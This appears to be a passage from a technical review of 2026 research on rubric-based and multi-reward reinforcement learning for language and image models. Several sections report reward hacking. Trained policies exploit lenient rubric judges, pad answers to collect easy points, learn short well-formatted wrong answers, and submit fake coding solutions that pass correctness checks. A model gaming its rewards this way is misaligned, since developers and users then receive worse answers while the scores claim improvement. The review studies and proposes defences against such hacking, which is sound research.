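Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one is often longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The researchers then measured how often a judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with criteria a model had written from the prompt, and with the experts' criteria:

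| Judge | No rubric | Model-written criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written criteria added 22 to 28 points for every judge tested. The judges aren't the newest models, but the gain was nearly as large for strong judges as for weak ones. It would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers chose the test pairs to mislead judges.

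Depending on the method, model-written rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. For example, one user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query for use with MongoDB, a database that doesn't use SQL. The experts required an answer to state that this is unrealistic and to define which queries the code supports. The model's rubric required a particular software library and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

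Sampling more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight did raise Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy, from 75.4% to 85.3%. Even with human criteria, a judge sometimes noted that an answer failed an essential requirement and still chose it because its explanation was better.

RubricBench seems to conflict with the HealthBench runs, where model-written rubrics did as well as human ones. But models wrote the HealthBench rubrics from reference answers, while in RubricBench they had only the prompt. Models may be much better at turning a known good answer into criteria than at working out what a good answer needs.

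Rubrics can also be based on human votes. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model write five rubrics for each labelled pair of pictures, then checks whether a judge using each rubric picks the picture people preferred. A model rewrites the rubrics that fail, discards those that keep failing, and combines the rest into one rubric for the whole task. The combined rubric raised the accuracy of three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four benchmarks. It also reduced their bias towards pictures in a particular position. Without a rubric, swapping the two pictures changed a judge's preference rate by 30 to 35 points. Rubrics written without labelled examples reduced this change only to 28–32 points, while rubrics guided by examples reduced it to 9–10. Making the criteria explicit therefore did little to reduce the bias unless they were based on human votes.

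To train an image generator, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* samples two pictures per prompt and gives a fixed positive reward to the one the judge prefers and a fixed negative reward to the other. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and to 0.74 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper says this preserves the structure of human preferences, but the generator gets only one bit per comparison, less information than a scalar score contains. The main results also don't include a generator trained with the same judge but no rubric.

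### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, or if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

To measure judge error, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions.

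Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another mistake, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives high marks for empty assurances or general safety advice when the required content is absent.

Missing criteria remain a problem even with a better judge. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the frontier judges preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. If judgments without a rubric are closer to what people want, this is a clear case of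 reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cause that fits the pattern. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% checks for errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell slightly. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

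### Cheap points that offset a missed essential

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria causes much of the damage. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physicians' criteria left out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

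The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the scores are summed, a policy can therefore increase its reward by replacing the key advice with a mention of one more item.

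They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the judge combined them. The physicians' score after training was 34.9 when a group of criteria counted only if an answer met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge rated the whole checklist at once. Limiting the length of answers or changing the weights hardly helped (27.1 and 25.3). The way the criteria are combined thus explains a third or more of the fall, but every version ended far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes the remaining loss to rewards that still increase when an answer adds material.

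Rubric training had better results on writing tasks in the same experiments. Scores on the separate criteria rose by 16 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing differs, but they suggest that the trained model may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

### What readable criteria make possible

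Written criteria make these failures easier to find and fix. Each criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics was a sentence with a number attached, so they could calculate how much weight the rubrics gave to unwanted content, which nobody can do directly on HPSv3. A developer who finds a new fault can also add a criterion for it without collecting votes or retraining a reward model.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses written criteria to catch reward hacks that its developers had already observed, though such criteria can't catch faults that nobody has noticed. Some reward models had led the generator to add garbled text that nobody requested, so a judge now checks each picture for it. Excessive photorealism is hard to recognise in a single picture, so the judge compares each picture with one that the original generator made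 for the same prompt and checks whether the new one is more photorealistic.

Developers can look for unnoticed exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the two on unfamiliar prompts during training. The gap stays constant if the training judge is always too generous, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit that judge. The method also leaves out criteria at random during training to make exploitation harder. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment where they give the judge a known bias, so they can tell when the policy starts to exploit it.

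Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. When training used the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the frontier judges' scores peaked, although the weak judge's scores kept rising.

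A judge can check only as carefully as the computing budget allows. AutoRubric-T2I needs 20 judge calls per picture, and Kao and colleagues estimate that this takes about 21 times as much computation as a reward model such as HPSv3. Each of their training batches had 48 prompts with 24 pictures each, which required 23,040 calls. Learning the rules takes only two to four hours on four graphics processors. The expense of checking encourages developers to use small judges during training. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run than GPT-OSS-120B, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that the lower price is partly why weak judges remain common. In their experiments, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one.

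## How separate scores are combined for training

A developer who scores fidelity, layout and lighting separately still needs one advantage per output, because the policy takes only one step at a time. Developers usually add up the scores and run GRPO on the total, which can throw away distinctions that the separate scores preserved.

### Two successes that count as one

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem using groups of two answers. Each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In both groups, one answer earns nothing. The other earns one point in the first group and both points in the second. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

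Totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. With totals of 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. (These figures use n − 1 in the standard deviation; using n would give −1 and +1 in both groups.) A response that meets both criteria therefore gets no more reinforcement than if it met only one.

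GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward before adding:

A = Σ wₖ ( rₖ − group mean of rₖ ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

Here rₖ is the answer's score on reward k, and wₖ is that reward's weight. The better answer now has an advantage of 0.707 if it scores higher on one reward and 1.414 if it scores higher on both. A final step normalises the sums over the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

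In groups of two, GDPO changes only how much each group counts. GRPO already favours the better answer in both groups, and GDPO makes the second group count twice as much. In larger groups, GDPO can also change the order of the answers. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. Their total scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives advantages of 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37, which puts the correct answer first because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group.

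However, Liu and colleagues' example with three answers doesn't work. The rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but that is true only of each reward separately. The first normalises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so with equal weights the sum used in training is still zero for every answer. Unequal weights would give non-zero advantages, but they would do so under GRPO too.

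Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that the collapse also affects continuous rewards. If the other answers in a group stay fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on the sum of its rewards. GDPO avoids that collapse but still produces one number per answer, so other combinations of rewards can tie.

### Normalising also changes the weights

Dividing reward k by its standard deviation in the current group, σₖ, gives it an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ. For a yes/no reward that a share p of the answers meet, σ is roughly √(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, this is 0.50 if eight answers meet the criterion and 0.24 if either one or 15 do, so a point counts about twice as much in the one-answer and 15-answer cases. GDPO therefore strengthens the signal from a rare success on a hard criterion and from a rare failure on an easy one.

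Normalising can also undo a developer's choices. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. In a plain sum, correctness can vary up to six times as much as format. GDPO removes this difference, so a developer who chose the wider range to prioritise correctness has to restore that priority through the weights.

The effective weights change from prompt to prompt, so no single fixed weight reproduces them. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) compared fixed weights with normalising each reward separately, using an image generator trained with rewards for readable text, colour and PickScore. Text and colour scores got worse as PickScore's weight was raised to 4, 7 and 10. Normalising each reward separately gave the best text and colour scores of all the variants, and a higher PickScore than the run with a weight of 4.

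### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the maths and code runs, answers of at most 4,000 tokens also earned a reward. AIME is a difficult maths competition. The code figures are averages over four benchmarks for the run with three rewards.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
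| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 37.5% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Answers over the limit | 79.4% | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Programs with bugs | 34.8% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

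The tool-use results are the most reliable because they average five runs. On AIME, GDPO avoided most of GRPO's loss of accuracy but was no more accurate than the untrained model. With two larger models, GDPO ended 2 to 7 points below the untrained model on AIME, and GRPO 5 to 9 points below. On easier maths benchmarks, the two methods often scored within a point of each other.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a smaller benefit when they trained four coding models on seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO had nearly the same average scores for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Their own method leaves the sum of the rewards alone and changes only the denominator:

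A = ( R − group mean of R ) / √( Σₖ Σₘ ρₖₘ )

where R is an answer's total and ρₖₘ is the correlation between rewards k and m in the group. Within any group, this multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number. It can't recover a distinction that the sum has lost, yet its average scores were 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's.

Such a gain has to come from how much each group counts or from the overall strength of the updates. When the seven code rewards are positively correlated, the new denominator shrinks the advantages to about a third or less, while any KL penalty keeps its full strength. Weaker updates may therefore explain part of the improvement. The same could apply to GDPO, which also changes how much each group counts, so its results don't show that lost distinctions were GRPO's main problem.

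### Why a larger weight may not protect a hard objective

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. None of the three rewards was faulty by itself, but the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. Its average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards.

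Giving correctness more weight than length doesn't help when a problem is too hard for the policy and every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns 0.5. A correct long answer then scores 1 and a wrong short one scores 0.5, so the total ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, correctness doesn't vary within the group, so its weight has no effect. If half of the answers are short, GRPO gives them an advantage of about +1 and gives the long ones about −1. Lowering the length weight to 0.01 would change nothing, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. Training on hard problems thus pushes the policy toward short answers, although these may be the problems that need long reasoning.

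Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights had little effect in practice. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, the share of answers over the length limit changed by less than half a percentage point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight on length reached 0.25. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, giving correctness twice the weight of each of the other rewards raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, which was still 10 points below the untrained model.

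Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that GRPO's normalisation caused much of the harm to accuracy that they attribute to fixed weights. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, which doesn't normalise totals within each group. But PPO also improved the format much less than GRPO did, so it may simply have optimised all the rewards less.

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. A reward gains weight if its average is lower than the others', if it fluctuates a lot or if it has stopped improving. This raised accuracy to 60.7%, but format and length scores were each about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. An equal-weight average of the three test scores fell from 75.4 to 66.7. AMRP is therefore better here only if accuracy matters more than the other two rewards, whereas the original weights treated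 all three equally. AMRP did better on answering questions with citations, where correctness rose from 38.4 to 43.7 and citation quality from 63.7 to 74.6.

### Paying for the easy reward only after the hard one

A more direct solution is to pay for the easy quality only when the hard one is good enough:

conditioned easy reward = easy reward if hard reward ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

For maths, this means that a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so a group of wrong answers no longer teaches the policy to be brief. These are Liu and colleagues' AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

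| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The untrained model had 55.4% accuracy and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Training with GDPO and the conditioned reward improved both accuracy and adherence to the limit, although more answers were too long than with the ordinary length reward. The weights also worked more predictably, with the share of long answers rising steadily as the weight on the conditioned reward was lowered from 1 to 0.25.

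Two other works report similar benefits. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that gained reward from its behaviour while its answers got worse. Making the behavioural rewards proportional to correctness stopped this. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a correctness reward by a second reward for resembling human work. On one coding task, fake solutions easily passed the correctness check but were easy to tell from human work. They still got part of the reward when the two rewards were added, but none when they were multiplied. On bug fixing, it made little difference whether the rewards were added or multiplied.

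Such a gate can also prevent any learning if the policy almost never gives a correct answer, because the reward is then almost always zero. In that case, *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems. A gate also makes mistakes in the correctness check more harmful, since a wrong answer that passes the check becomes eligible for every other reward.

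The condition can also be something other than correctness, such as length. Ye and colleagues train a model to caption images and reward good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's. This discourages long captions that list everything and short ones that avoid errors by saying little. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their full method improved results on all three of their main benchmarks. An earlier method raised the usefulness of captions for answering questions by 12.6 points, compared with 5.0 for theirs. But it also made captions three times as long and lowered their score in head-to-head comparisons by 16.6 points, while Ye and colleagues' method raised that score by 30.2.

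### Votes, checklists and gates in the Arena study

The most detailed test of these ideas on images comes from Arena, the company behind LMArena. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, published in October 2026, combines three rewards:

- The preference reward is a Bradley–Terry model based on a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. Arena trained it on about 5 million votes from its site, covering pictures from more than 100 generators.
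- The faithfulness reward is the share of yes/no questions about requested content that a picture passes, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. If there is no hat, any question about the hat's shape fails automatically.
- The constraint reward uses similar questions to check for unwanted content, such as scenery behind an object that should have a plain background.

Penalising every unrequested detail would make pictures dull. A prompt for an Impressionist country road leaves room for added details such as flowers, but a prompt for a pixel-art spaceship with no background leaves no room for them. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up about 31%. In a sample of 400 prompts, the model's labels agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

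The researchers normalised each reward over the training batch and added the three with equal weights. They trained on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, with a method that, like GRPO, compares several pictures for the same prompt. Two AI judges then compared pictures from the trained generator with those from the original FLUX.2, an open image generator. A win rate of 0.5 means no preference. The researchers ran most versions twice, once with Arena's own preference reward and once with PickScore in its place:

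| Rewards used in training | Gemini judge, Arena reward | Gemini judge, PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge, Arena reward | GPT-5.4 judge, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| All three, constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
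| All three, constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |

The faithfulness-only run doesn't use a preference reward, so its results repeat.

Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards worked better than using either alone in every column. Neither reward alone clearly improved the generator, so this is good evidence that each measures something the other misses. The evidence for the constraint reward is less consistent. With Arena's preference reward, adding gated constraints raised the win rate by about 5 points when Gemini was the judge and by less than half a point when GPT-5.4 was. Applying constraints to every prompt did worse than applying them only to strict prompts in all four columns, although one of the gaps is tiny.

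### What preference training alone did

The preference-only runs on FLUX.2 directly test optimising a single score. With Arena's reward, the pictures remained at least as attractive as the original generator's, but their win rate on faithfulness fell below 50% and kept falling. Training on PickScore also reduced faithfulness. The closest equivalent on Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, did much worse, with a win rate of 26.6% as judged by Gemini. That run combined Arena's preference reward with a reward for readable text, which the researchers added to every Ideogram 4 run because training could damage the generator's lettering.

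The study attributes this to combining qualities in one score, which lets gains in attractiveness make up for missing content. That fits the results, but the users whose votes trained the reward model may accept missing content in return for attractiveness. Arena didn't enter the preference-only generators in its live vote, which would have shown whether users liked them. The AI judges used a list of criteria that puts faithfulness to the prompt first.

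Training the preference model on more votes made its reward more useful in combination with the others. The gated combination had a win rate of 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full dataset.

### A veto instead of a penalty

The written checks for garbled text and excessive photorealism came from 205 failures that the researchers examined after the first round of training. When a check finds a fault that matters for the prompt, it cancels any positive preference reward:

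z_new = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A picture with garbled text and a score of +1.5 drops to 0, the batch average, while one with garbled text and a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture without faults keeps its score and gets no bonus, so the policy can't earn reward just by satisfying the checks.

The researchers also tried adding the checks as a fourth reward with a weight of 1. In Gemini's judgments, the win rate was 0.635 with the veto and 0.526 with the added reward, and GPT-5.4's judgments put the two in the same order. Normalisation may explain part of the gap. If 90% of pictures pass a check and its result is normalised like the other rewards, passing adds 0.33 and failing subtracts 3.0, which is enough to outweigh almost anything else about a picture. The researchers tried only one weight, so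 a smaller one might have done better.

The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, which was 0.642 for the same recipe without it, but it raised the share of the generator's wins decided by clean text from 3% to 9%. It isn't a strict veto, because a picture with garbled text can still earn the faithfulness and constraint rewards, and training will reinforce it if those are high enough. Leaving out the check for whether a fault matters for the prompt lowered Gemini's win rate to 0.559 with Arena's preference reward but made no difference with PickScore.

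### Averaging two trained models

Arena's final step combines models instead of rewards. Each training run leaves the original generator unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to its parameters. The researchers averaged the adjustments from the run with the veto and the run without it. As judged by Gemini, this raised the win rate to 0.660 with Arena's preference reward and 0.626 with PickScore. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave 0.644 and 0.561 respectively, so the benefit seems to depend on combining different rewards, at least with PickScore.

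The two runs had different weaknesses. The run without the veto clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the run with the veto on 234, but they both clearly lost on only 92. The averaged model won 56% of comparisons on the prompts where only the run without the veto had clearly lost, and 40% where only the run with the veto had. Any new model would show some of this recovery, because these are prompts on which one of the runs did unusually badly.

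### Live votes and the study's limits

Real users then compared the generators in blind votes on Arena's site. The original FLUX.2 scored 1,133, the gated model 1,190 and the averaged model 1,202. The averaged model's 69-point gain is well outside the reported margins of about 14 points for each score. On the usual Elo scale, it corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons, somewhat less than the 66% estimated from Gemini's judgments. For Ideogram 4, the gated combination with the added text reward gained about 20 points, or an expected win rate of 53%, but the margins are wide enough that the true gain could be very small.

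The votes are the strongest evidence in the study. They show that the whole recipe works, but not which parts are necessary. The comparisons between parts depend on AI judges, and each version had only one training run. For every run, the researchers reported the best of five checkpoints, which Gemini chose using the same 1,000 prompts, so the win rates are somewhat too high. Gemini models also wrote the checklists and labelled the prompts, so Gemini as a judge may share their idea of a good picture. The two judges sometimes disagreed about whether training had helped. For Ideogram 4 trained on preference, faithfulness and readable text, the win rate was 0.401 with Gemini as the judge and 0.579 with GPT-5.4.

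On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the gated combination scored 0.563 and preference with faithfulness scored 0.556, so the constraint reward added little there. It may matter mainly for the long, specific prompts that Arena's users write. The averaged model still scored higher than both, at 0.601.

### Minimums and quantiles

Instead of adding scores, a developer can train on the lowest one, so that strength in one quality can't make up for weakness in another. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared this with several other rules on language models that are now old. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each. The rules for combining the scores included:

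- a weighted sum
- the minimum, and a soft version that gives low scores most of the weight
- the lower-third quantile, roughly the fourth-lowest of the 12 scores
- the median
- the mean, minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the 12th root

When Williams used these rules for combining scores to train GPT-2-medium, every rule did much better than a single preference model, and the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. In theory, taking the minimum score should matter a great deal when outputs tend to be excellent on one quality and terrible on another. Such outputs may be uncommon from a small model after light training, and some of the principles were strongly correlated. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the rules would compare under heavy optimisation of a strong model.

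The minimum is also hard to use with Bradley–Terry scores because they have no natural zero. Suppose a picture scores 2 for fidelity, 1 for layout and 0.5 for lighting, so the minimum is the lighting score. Adding 5 to every lighting score doesn't change any predictions about votes, but it makes layout the minimum, so training ignores lighting. Before using the minimum or a quantile, a developer has to decide which level of lighting is as bad as a given level of layout. Checklists make this easier because the share of questions passed has a fixed range, although passing half of the questions may still mean different things for different qualities.

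### Pareto fronts as training targets

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, avoid a fixed weighted sum. They argue that each prompt has its own highest achievable scores, and that pushing every picture towards the same target encourages hacking where the target is out of reach. Their method works as follows:

1. The generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and several reward models score them.
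2. The pictures that no other picture beats on all scores form that prompt's Pareto front.
3. Training moves the scores of new, worse pictures towards this front. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, decides which picture moves towards which target.
4. GPT-4o looks for signs of collapse and removes the reward models that cause it. Training then continues with the remaining ones, using better pictures found along the way as new targets.

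The researchers started with four reward models and ended with two, ICT and HP, which best predicted human preferences. They measured joint domination, the share of pictures that beat the original generator's on every reward. If beating the original on each of four rewards were an independent coin toss, the share would be about 6%.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
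|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Equal-weight sum of four rewards | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Best weighted sum on each measure | 29.5% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

In a study with 10 annotators, people preferred the Pareto-guided pictures to the original generator's 76% of the time and to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time, but to pictures trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. Choosing good reward models may therefore account for much of the benefit. Every weighted sum included the two weaker reward models, so the comparison doesn't show how well a weighted sum of only ICT and HP would work. The method also didn't preserve every quality, since CLIP's prompt-matching score was higher for the new generator on only 44% of prompts.

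Without optimal transport, the share of pictures better on all four rewards fell to 10.8%, so the matching seems to help. But the approach becomes less selective as rewards are added. If scores are independent, on average between four and five of 50 pictures are on the Pareto front for two rewards, compared with about 19 for four. Most of the remaining choice then depends on distances between scores, and rewards with a larger numerical spread affect those distances more.

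### Who sets the weights

Every one of these rules implies some exchange rate between qualities. They differ in who chooses it and how easy it is to see:

| Rule | What determines the exchange rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model fitted to votes | The voters, and which pairs are in the data |
| Weighted sum | The developer's weights and the range of each score |
| Separately normalised rewards | The developer's weights, divided by each score's current spread |
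| Minimum or quantile | How the developer lines up the different scales |
| Threshold or gate | The developer's choice of which quality comes first and what level is enough |
| Veto | The developer's list of faults and the judge that detects them |
| Adaptive weights | An algorithm, following a rule the developer chose |
| Pareto targets | The pictures the generator can already make, and the spread of each score |
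| Averaged models | The rewards in each run and the proportions of the mixture |

Some methods divide the decision about how to weight the scores between the developer and an algorithm. In Safe RLHF, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the developer requires a certain level of safety and the algorithm keeps adjusting the weight on safety to meet it. Lu and colleagues designed their gradient-based method for cases where nobody has stated a preference between the objectives. In the Arena study, users affect how the scores are combined through their prompts, because a strict request turns on the constraint reward.

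A developer can also fit the weights to votes and then change them. When Williams fit the weights with logistic regression, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. That preference would have been hidden in a single reward model's score, but with separate scores a developer can set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new votes. The combined score then no longer rewards flattery, though it predicts the existing votes slightly less well.
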